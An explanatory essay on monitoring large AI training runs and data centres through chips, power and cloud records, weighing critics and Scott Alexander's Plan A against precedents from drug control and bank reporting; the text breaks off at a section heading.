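# Monitoring AI data centres, compared with the monitoring of money, drugs and hazardous materials

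## What a large training run is and why it can be seen

Monitoring AI compute means keeping track of who is training large artificial-intelligence models, where, and with how much computing power. Governments already collect some of this information, and some researchers want them to collect more. The most capable models come from a few very large computations, so a government that knew of each one could question the developer before release or check whether a rival state was keeping a promise. Critics object that this would require either unprecedented cooperation between states and firms or a surveillance state. Defenders answer that banks, drug makers and holders of dangerous materials are already subject to comparable rules. Both positions depend on how much of a large AI project an outsider can see, which depends mostly on the hardware.

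### Chips, data centres and training

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To set them, the developer starts from random values, runs text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should have been, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Computers repeat this over enormous quantities of data, and the whole computation is called a training run. Running the finished model for its users is called inference, and it needs the same kind of machine.

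Nearly all of the work in a training run is multiplication and addition, so people in the field measure a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An AI chip is a processor that does many of these operations at once. Analysts commonly compare chips with Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and count them in "H100-equivalents". *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak rate of operations by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

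A data centre is the building or campus where the chips run, with their power supply and cooling. An AI data centre uses much more electricity for its size than an ordinary one. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical cabinet in an ordinary data centre and enough for 100 American homes. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips to absorb it. The liquid passes the heat to water, which releases it to the outside air through rows of large chillers or cooling towers.

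### How big a run is

Four numbers give the size of a run:

total FLOP = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak in use × seconds

The second number is the chip's rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second when each value takes up 8 binary digits. At 16 digits, also common in training, the speed halves to about 10^15 operations a second. The third number accounts for the large share of time that chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another.

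Suppose a developer runs 30,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Together they perform 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 1.2 × 10^19, operations a second. At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP, a reporting threshold lawmakers have used, takes about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, so the chips alone account for 21 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips once servers, networking and cooling are included. The total is then about 42 megawatts, as much as some 40,000 American homes use.

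A developer could do the same run with 10,000 of these chips instead of 30,000, but it would take about 290 days. If the developer managed to train with 8-bit numbers throughout, the original 30,000 chips could finish in 48 days while drawing about the same power. Someone who knows only the hardware and the dates can therefore estimate a range for the size of a run, but not its exact size.

Grok-3, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025, was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That record is almost certainly out of date, because Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and developers now say little about their runs. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on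 the forum LessWrong, gives an unofficial estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. If the trend holds, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Data centres have grown along with training runs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (November edition) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with computing equipment that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is at 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

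Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If the whole campus worked on one job at 40% use, it would finish the 96-day example in about four days. Companies seldom give a whole campus to one job, but an inspector who waited for signs of a particular run might still have less than a week to notice it. The campus itself takes a year or two to build and stays in place afterwards.

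### Four properties of compute

The usual argument for monitoring compute rather than other ingredients of AI comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Its 19 contributors include OpenAI staff as well as academics. Anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can pass it on at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and the paper lists four useful properties: large quantities of compute can be detected, measured and withheld from particular users, and few firms make the chips.

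A project that needs thousands of chips and tens of megawatts is hard to hide. The best evidence is the work of Epoch AI, which has no legal powers and relies on satellite photographs, building permits, company statements and occasionally drone or thermal images. When its staff do not know what chips a site holds, they infer its power from the cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI says that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. As of September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The method also works in China, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of computing equipment.

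A government that can demand electricity records ought to do better than 44%. But Epoch AI finds sites below 100 megawatts much harder to locate, and the 42-megawatt example is well below that. Photographs of chillers also don't show who is using a data centre, and Epoch AI concedes that outsiders often do not know for sure once the site has been built.

The operator of a data centre knows, or can find out, whether a customer is running a large training run. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that an operator can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type, at what hours and with how much internet traffic, without reading the customer's data. Inference needs constant traffic to and from users, while a training run typically reads data stored on site, so the two tend to look different from outside.

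This holds only for big projects. AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures better than any human could, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, according to Heim and colleagues. By the formula above, a hundred H100s would do that in a month, using little more power than one modern cabinet.

Computing power is **excludable**, because a seller can refuse to ship a chip and a data centre can close a customer's account. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with mixed results. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who argues for tighter controls,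 told a US Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* that Chinese companies also rent chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and even Virginia. American export rules do not stop this because they apply to where the physical chip goes.

Rented chips are easier to monitor than smuggled ones. The owner of a rented chip knows the customer and can cut off access, whereas whoever holds a smuggled chip has a strong reason to hide it.

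**Quantifiable.** Sastry and colleagues write that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. Measuring it is easy for whoever holds the logs, since three of the four numbers in the formula are on record and engineers routinely track the fourth. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, says outsiders can estimate it from the hardware and training time if someone has disclosed them, otherwise from the cost of the run, and failing that can guess from the model's test scores. The world's stock of chips is also an estimate, because chip companies do not consistently publish exact sales, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's count span a factor of about two. The claim about verification is therefore weaker than the claim about measurement, at least until someone outside the company can see the logs.

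**Few firms make the chips.** The evidence is strongest on this point. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025, chips designed by Nvidia provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide. Nvidia has its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, as do Google, Amazon and AMD, and TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory beside each processor. TSMC and the memory makers depend on machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those.

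Ownership is also fairly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

China is a small exception so far to the single supply chain. Huawei, its leading chip designer, has its chips made by SMIC, a Chinese foundry. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so in H100-equivalents its output would be 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. Feith cites a lower estimate, from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, of 1% to 2% of American output. The main obstacle is a shortage of memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near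 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, although Epoch AI also expects the shortage to ease towards the end of the decade. A system that counted chips as they left TSMC would therefore cover the great majority of new compute today, but none of SMIC's output, which a rival government controls.

### Whose help monitoring needs

No single party has the whole picture. What each could contribute is roughly this:

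| Party | Examples | What it can know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designers | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | How many chips of each type they have sold, and to whom |
| Chip factories and their suppliers | TSMC, SMIC; the memory makers; ASML | How many chips leave the plant for each designer |
| Compute providers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Which customer uses how many chips, and when |
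| AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | The total FLOP of a run, its purpose, and what the model can do |
| Electricity suppliers | Grid companies, owners of on-site gas plants | How much power a site draws, and since when |
| Governments | United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | Customs, export and permit records; they can also compel the others to report |

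Some of these parties can check on each other. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI, so a second firm could confirm or contradict what those two developers report. Google and Meta own data centres. When they train on their own chips, the provider and the developer are the same company, so an outside check has to come from the chip's seller or the power supply.

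Power records also have gaps. The Abilene site was designed to start on gas turbines next to the buildings and connect to the grid later. Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed turbines before it had permits for them.

Questioning only the best-known AI labs would not be enough either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Most of the rest is presumably put to harmless use, but only the companies that own the chips could confirm this.

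The governments are the hardest to coordinate. The United States has authority over Nvidia and most of the big data centres, Taiwan over TSMC, the Netherlands over ASML, and China over Huawei and SMIC. Even allies do not always act together. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China chipmaking equipment that American rules are meant to keep from it.

All these firms would have to report, and these governments would have to let one another check the reports. Would that take a kind of cooperation that no existing monitoring system has achieved? Could it be done without the powers of a surveillance state?

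## What "unprecedented cooperation" would mean

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the clearest version of the critics' answer in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences for developers or a ban on publishing a model's parameters. They argue that nonproliferation "would require unprecedented levels of international coordination" because many organisations already know how to build capable models, and a state or a rich company can easily afford the computing. They add that monitoring data centres will become less practical as training gets cheaper, and that governments would need "increasingly draconian measures" to keep the limits working.

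Other critics focus on one half of this. In 2023 the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* dismissed worldwide control of AI, arguing that no major power would hold back while its adversaries continued, openly or in secret. The blogger thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, worries more about a system that succeeds, since control of the world's compute would seem draconian to anyone in another context and would give great power to whoever ran it.

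### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. To restrain large training runs, a government must know about nearly all of them.
2. It can know about them only with help from firms and foreign states.
3. No existing monitoring system gets that kind of help.
4. So monitoring is infeasible, unless governments take on the powers of a surveillance state.

The number of training runs a government needs to know about depends on its purpose. It can usefully question developers before they release models even if it misses three of the roughly 30 models that Epoch AI expects above 10^26 FLOP by early 2027. But it may need to know about every run if it wants proof that a rival is not secretly building something decisive.

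The largest training runs keep growing, but a model as good as today's best will take less compute to train each year. A government that only wants to know about the most capable models of the moment can keep watching the biggest data centres, but one that wants to keep a particular ability, such as help with making a bioweapon, out of private hands will have to watch smaller and smaller machines. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write Plan A, a July 2026 proposal for joint American and Chinese control of AI chips, admits in *Introducing Plan A* that such a deal becomes unenforceable once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model.

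Monitoring clearly needs firms' help, since they hold the sales records and usage logs. The need for foreign states' help is less absolute. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance with an AI agreement and sorts them by the access they require. A state can use some of them alone, but others work only if the other side admits inspectors or both sides agree on special hardware. A government can also regulate the data centres on its own soil, which in the American case hold most of the world's AI compute, but customers can rent elsewhere. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance* compares nine areas of AI policy and finds strong benefits from international cooperation in the oversight of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits in data privacy. That is a good reason to seek other states' help,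 but it doesn't show that nothing works without it.

Most of the confusion comes from the claim that no existing system gets this much cooperation. It could mean that no system monitors so many people, collects so much information about them, or delegates so much of the state's work to private firms. It could also mean that no system depends on cooperation between rival states, or that none has to catch so close to every violation. A precedent that refutes one of these claims doesn't refute the others. For example, banks report on their customers, but we can't infer from this whether China would admit American inspectors.

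The conclusion treats two separate problems as one. Monitoring would be infeasible if rivals refused to join or if large runs were too easy to hide. It would create a surveillance state if it collected detailed information about many people. A plan could have either problem without the other. Monitoring might be possible even without a precedent, because every existing kind of monitoring system was once new.

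### Five measures

To compare compute monitoring with banking, drug control or nuclear inspection, it helps to ask the same five questions of each:

1. How many people or firms does the state watch?
2. How much does it learn about each of them?
3. How far does it make firms watch others on its behalf?
4. How many states must take part, and do they include rivals?
5. What miss rate can the system tolerate, given its purpose?

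The number of sites is modest. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States. The number of people affected is harder to estimate because it depends on what is monitored. Logging chip-hours affects only the companies that own or rent the chips, while reading the text that passes through those chips affects everyone who uses a chatbot. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of Plan A on the forum LessWrong, objects that taps on data-centre cables would let governments read users' text, and that if most of the economy comes to run on AI, as Plan A predicts, governments could watch almost everything.

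The state can learn as little as the address of a building or as much as the exact code and data inside it. It can also have access to a machine without having access to its contents. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design in which devices on the network record what the chips have done, but the inspecting side receives only signed hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but any change to the file produces a different hash. The operator keeps the readable records and cannot alter them later without getting caught.

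Some duties also demand more of firms than others. A company may have to report only on itself. It may instead have to identify its customers, judge whether their activity is suspicious and report it to the authorities, or refuse to serve them. Richardson and colleagues start from earlier proposals that data-centre companies should enforce government rules on AI developers, a duty near the demanding end of this range.

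On the fourth measure, which states take part matters more than how many. Thirty allies may be easier to bring in than one rival. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to block enforcement against it. If that is right, it is a strong argument against a treaty with China but hardly any argument against a reporting law for American companies. It also matters whether rivals only adopt similar rules or also let each other check compliance.

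The tolerable miss rate is the measure people most often leave out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) seeks to prevent a permanent loss of human control by halting the development of AI far beyond human ability until someone can develop it safely. A single successful cheat might defeat the whole system. Plan A tolerates a somewhat higher miss rate. Alexander reports its estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

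Even a small share of the world's chips provides a lot of computing power. Nvidia's output for 2026 alone should equal about 23 million H100s. If 1.5% of that output went missing and someone gathered the chips in one place, those 345,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over eight days, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. A miss rate that is acceptable under Plan A would therefore be far too high for a system meant to catch every run above that threshold.

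### Six levels of monitoring

"Monitoring" covers anything from a register of buildings to a remote off switch. The table lists six levels, from least to most demanding. A government could skip some of them, for instance by inspecting sites without making cloud companies identify their customers.

| Level | Whom the state watches | What it learns | What firms must do | States that must take part | What it would still miss |
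| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register chips and sites | Chip makers, large buyers, data-centre owners | Where the chips are, but not their use | Report their own sales and holdings | One, for its own territory; more to follow exports | Smuggled and undeclared chips |
| Report runs above a threshold | The developers of the largest models | The size, date and purpose of a run | Report on themselves | One, for its own developers | Developers who lie or stay below the threshold |
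| Identify customers | Everyone who rents many chips | Who they are and how much they use | Check customers, perhaps refuse them | One at first; others, to stop customers going abroad | Firms that train on their own chips |
| Inspect sites | The same owners | Whether the declared chips are there | Admit inspectors | Rivals, if they are to check each other | Secret sites; what the chips compute |
| Check what the chips compute | Developers, and possibly their users | What code ran, or proof of it | Install equipment and keep records | Rivals, who must also trust the equipment | Anything on hidden chips |
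| Halt the computation | The same parties | Nothing more | Accept outside control of their machines | In the strongest form, a rival holds the switch | Anything on hidden chips |

A government can learn about capacity from registration and about use from reporting, though very few companies report. *Ninety-five theses on AI*, a list of policy arguments on LessWrong, calls compute thresholds for the leading labs "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", at least as a temporary measure. But reporting relies on developers to supply the facts, and a developer who wants to hide a training run won't report it.

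Identifying customers makes it possible to check a developer's records against the provider's. It is also the first level at which companies have to monitor someone else. The number of people affected depends almost entirely on how many chips a customer must rent before the law applies. A minimum of 10,000 chips would cover a few large developers, while a minimum of eight would also cover university laboratories and small firms.

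Inspection needs no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. This is routine when a government inspects its own companies, but the same work becomes much harder when the inspectors work for a rival state.

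Technical checks of the computation can be mild or very intrusive, depending on the design. An inspector using hashes could ask for a sample of the records, rerun that part of the work and see whether the hashes match. A tap that carries readable text would also let the inspector see what users typed. Both would count as verification, which is partly why supporters and critics seem to be describing different things.

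The power to halt lets a government stop data centres from running but gives it no new information about them. Under Plan A, as described in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and the chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working. A false alarm in a reporting system leads to some questions, but a false alarm here could shut down a good part of an economy. The LessWrong critique points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of dangerous AI might be the opinions of a panel of experts who disagree with one another. A government could also have a weaker power over its own industry, such as ordering a cloud company to close an account.

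### Alexander's case for chip rules

Plan A includes nearly all of these levels, and several readers called it an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. Scott Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He opens with a story, which he says he cannot source, about a Washington insider who was tired of people in Silicon Valley saying that enforcing some rule would take a world dictatorship. The insider would have to explain that the government had regulated eggs, milk or something similar that way for fifty years.

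Alexander's main comparison is with controlled substances, medicines such as Xanax and Adderall that can cause addiction. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them must register with the US government and submit to inspections, and the pharmacies must also show that they are secure. Each sale to a patient goes into a database open to every doctor in the state. Plan A would treat chip factories, chip buyers and data centres in much the same way. He thinks this would be easier than monitoring drugs, because chip factories are fewer than drug factories and belong to bigger companies.

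He then distinguishes a rule's direct harms from its indirect ones. A ban on cocaine directly stops people who enjoy the drug from getting it. Indirect harms can arise when enforcement expands the state's powers or drives people to dangerous evasion, and for cocaine they included no-knock drug raids, stop-and-frisk searches and the Mexican cartels. People who fear a surveillance state are worried about indirect harms, and Alexander sees no reason why paperwork for chip factories and cloud companies should cause them when paperwork for Xanax factories did not.

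Alexander guesses that the direct cost would be a few per cent on the price of AI chips. By his figures, the price of a given amount of computing power already falls by 30% a year. Xanax is a controlled substance, and a month's supply still costs only $14. But the controlled-substance rules cause a great deal of annoyance. Alexander, a psychiatrist, complains about forms, arguments with pharmacists, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages.

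He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for strictness of regulation. A footnote lists the guesses behind this estimate: 40th to 75th from him, 20th to 95th from a chip expert, and 60th to 97th from the AI model Claude Fable. Their simple average is 40th to 89th, so his headline estimate makes regulation under the plan look slightly stricter than the average does. None of these numbers was measured. The percentile also ranks industries only by how much their rules bother them, and leaves out how many outsiders the rules affect and whether a foreign government takes part.

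Alexander thinks much of what people fear from Plan A already happens without it. He also draws a comparison with banks. He says a bank knows who sold its customer a $9.99 sandwich and will alert the government if the seller was Iranian, and most people accept this. In January 2026 the Trump administration introduced bank-style customer checks for certain chip sales to China, and Alexander doubts that the people warning about Plan A noticed. He makes a similar point about chatbots. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities to a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company's leaders decided not to.

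He says the plan has substantial drawbacks. Besides the stricter rules for industry, it would ban the training of new models with published parameters after 2030, and it might eventually tax consumer hardware.

Judged by the five measures, Alexander's case is strong on the number of people watched. The drug database covers every patient who fills a prescription for Xanax, and a register of data centres would cover far fewer people. This somewhat weakens his remark that most people outside the Xanax factories were unaffected, but it supports his argument about chips. The bank comparison works for duties on firms, since banks watch their customers for the state. Neither comparison is evidence about rival countries, and one reader asked which agreement lets the United States inspect Chinese dairy farms. Alexander also doesn't say what share of illegal drug sales or dirty money these systems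 catch. His essay answers the fear of a surveillance state much better than the objection that monitoring is infeasible.

### What his readers objected to

Many of the replies were about how to distinguish AI chips from ordinary ones. Hardly anyone needs enriched uranium at home, but AI chips are specialised versions of something billions of people own. Alexander's answer is partly the price, since an H100 AI chip costs about $40,000. He adds that linking small devices together works badly. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, even though those machines had proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

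Readers with some knowledge of hardware disagreed about how wide the gap is between AI chips and consumer hardware. One said that AI chips are several orders of magnitude better for large models because they have large blocks of circuitry for multiplying matrices, very fast memory in the same package and fast links to one another. Another replied that the best gaming cards are not much weaker than data-centre cards, and that the main difference, memory, is less than tenfold. They may both be right, because the first was thinking of a whole cluster working on one model and the second of single cards. The distinction looks good enough for the runs that matter today, but a legal definition would also have to cover individual cards, for which the second reader's objection is valid.

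One commenter noted that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time. American food inspectors accept an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter and object to four. Another commenter answered that nobody makes money by selling apple butter with extra hair, while a chip maker could make a fortune from a chip that falls just outside the definition. That chip would become the cheapest way to train AI, and the regulator would have to widen the definition to cover it. After a few rounds, the rules might cover ordinary computers. This seems to me the strongest objection in the thread, because it holds even if nobody has bad intentions.

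Plan A lends this worry some support because it already includes possible limits on consumer hardware. If production of phones and computers were on track to reach about twice its current level, Plan A would cap it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s. Several programmers doubted that such a redesign is possible, since graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplication and addition. One borrowed the writer Cory Doctorow's argument that a legislator can ban hands-free phones from cars and still have cars, but nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except one.

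Some readers rejected the comparisons themselves. One, who regards drug scheduling and bank surveillance as two of the worst regulatory developments of the past fifty years, counted the likeness against Plan A. Another argued that enforcement turns oppressive when a government bans something that many people badly want and others sympathise with them, because each side keeps escalating. On that theory, chip registration is fairly safe because it directly frustrates only a few companies. A ban on models that people can run themselves is riskier, because individuals, businesses and even governments want them. The theory explains the difference between cocaine and Xanax better than Alexander's essay does, although the reader who proposed it conceded that it does not account for payment surveillance.

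### What a precedent can show

An existing monitoring system shows that a government can hold such a power without the country becoming a dictatorship. Legislators approved the system, officials run it, and firms comply with it. Its survival does not show that it catches what it is supposed to catch, or that its benefits justify its burdens, because some bad laws last for decades.

The precedents are also mixed. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also note that nuclear nonproliferation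 has required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

They say that effort was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. This is too strong for the largest training runs, which depend on chips from very few factories, but it is right about finished models, which anyone with a copy can pass on. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology, the nuclear comparison encourages false hopes of controlling the spread of models. A nuclear precedent may therefore help with counting chips, but not with recalling a model that has already leaked.

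A permanent tap on data centres could greatly increase a government's power in practice, even if the legal precedent for it is sound. Séb Krier, another critic of Plan A, objected that the plan's checks would detect a state that broke the deal but would not prevent a state from abusing the checks. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act. But today the government usually has to make a demand of a company, which can refuse or go to court. A permanent tap would remove that obstacle.

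A precedent also doesn't create the political will to repeat it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A assumes the political transformation it depends on. He notes that its authors individually give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that they see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives a chance of around 10% that a secret project would reach AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. By its authors' own estimates, then, politics is a bigger danger to the deal than hidden chips.

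Kapoor and Narayanan offer a test of justification that does not depend on precedent. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers and bypasses the normal process of government. A chip register would meet the first two conditions, and it would meet the third if a president ordered it instead of a legislature passing it. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask anyone who proposes such measures to say in advance where they would stop. Alexander partly does this by naming the rules he would accept, including the ones he dislikes. Readers who expect the definition of an AI chip to keep widening would want that limit written into the law.

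## How banks report on their customers

Banks are the largest example of private firms watching their customers for a government, which is why Alexander compared them with Plan A. Governments want banks to catch terrorist financing and money laundering, the practice of passing criminal proceeds through accounts and businesses until they look lawful. The American rules come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which lets the Treasury demand reports and records from financial firms. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects the reports. The act also covers casinos, insurers and dealers in precious stones.

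### Fifty years of additions

At first banks only had to report cash transactions above $10,000, under a 1972 Treasury rule. This required no judgement about the customer. A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for a bank's anti-money-laundering programme: internal procedures, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit (FinCEN, 2026). The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made these programmes compulsory and required banks to identify their customers (FinCEN, 2026).

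Since 2018 banks have also had to identify the people who own and run their company customers. According to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), this means everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it. Banks record each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number.

The law requiring banks to identify their customers came 31 years after the Bank Secrecy Act. It was the biggest single step, and it passed within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. It took another 17 years before banks also had to identify the owners of companies.

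### One customer's cash

The case of Dennis Hastert, Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1999 to 2007, involved most parts of the reporting system. In 2010 he agreed to pay a man $3.5 million to conceal his own past misconduct. Between June 2010 and April 2012 he made 15 cash withdrawals of $50,000 and gave the man the money about every six weeks, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ex-speaker Hastert charged with lying to FBI about hush money withdrawals* (2015).

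Each withdrawal was five times the limit, so his banks had to file a currency transaction report, usually called a cash report. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the steps. Software typically alerts the bank when a customer's cash transactions for the day total more than $10,000. Staff verify the identity of the person at the counter and record their name, address and taxpayer number. They do the same for anyone that person is acting for, then send FinCEN the form, which is not an allegation of wrongdoing.

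Banks also run software that flags unusual behaviour. What counts as unusual depends on the crime. In FinCEN's analysis of reports about human smuggling, money-transfer firms reported payments outside a customer's usual pattern and money sent to places along migration routes. In 59% of their reports, they cited the lack of any verifiable family tie between sender and recipient. Most alerts do not lead to a report. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

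An analyst at the bank decides which alerts matter, and may ask the customer. According to the indictment published by the Justice Department, bank staff questioned Hastert about the $50,000 withdrawals in about April 2012, nearly two years after the first one. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank suspects that it:

- involves money laundering or another crime,
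- is designed to evade the reporting rules, or
- has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

A bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after detecting the facts that call for one, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. If the bank's analyst decides against filing, the bank does not have to record why, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

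Nobody at the bank may tell the customer about the report. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, explains that a leak could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file. The transactions are not secret. A bank may ask where money came from, or tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, even if a well-informed customer could guess that a report was filed.

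In response to the bank's questions, Hastert began withdrawing less than $10,000 at a time in July 2012. He eventually took out $952,000 this way, according to the Justice Department. The FBI started looking into the withdrawals in 2013 and questioned him in December 2014, when he claimed to be keeping the cash for himself. A grand jury indicted him in May 2015 for evading the cash reports and lying to the FBI. He pleaded guilty to the first charge and received 15 months in prison. Prosecutors said he had been buying silence about his sexual abuse of a boy he had coached decades earlier. The abuse was too old to prosecute.

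He withdrew the first $750,000 over almost two years, in amounts large enough that the bank had to report each one, and nobody stopped him. He later got into trouble for trying to avoid those reports.

### Why splitting a payment is a crime

A reporting threshold doesn't work well if people can stay below it by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones, which is called structuring. Congress therefore made structuring an offence in 1986, and the next year the Treasury told banks to add up a customer's cash transactions over the day. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who splits a transaction "for the purpose of evading" a report, even if the money is lawful.

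Waldemar Ratzlaf's case tested what a person has to know to be guilty of structuring. He owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and returned with $100,000 in cash, but the casino told him it would have to report the payment. It then lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. Until shortly before his case, the appeals courts had agreed that prosecutors did not have to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033*. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a narrow majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that they did. Congress undid the effect of the ruling within months, and prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant knew of the reporting duty and meant to evade it.

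The offence catches people who have done nothing else wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a banking law ensnared former House Speaker Dennis Hastert* cites figures from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against seizures for suspected structuring. Annual seizures of this kind rose fivefold between 2005 and 2012, and in at least a third of the cases the government alleged no other crime. In 2019 Congress barred the tax authorities from seizing structured money unless it came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime.

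### Who reads the reports

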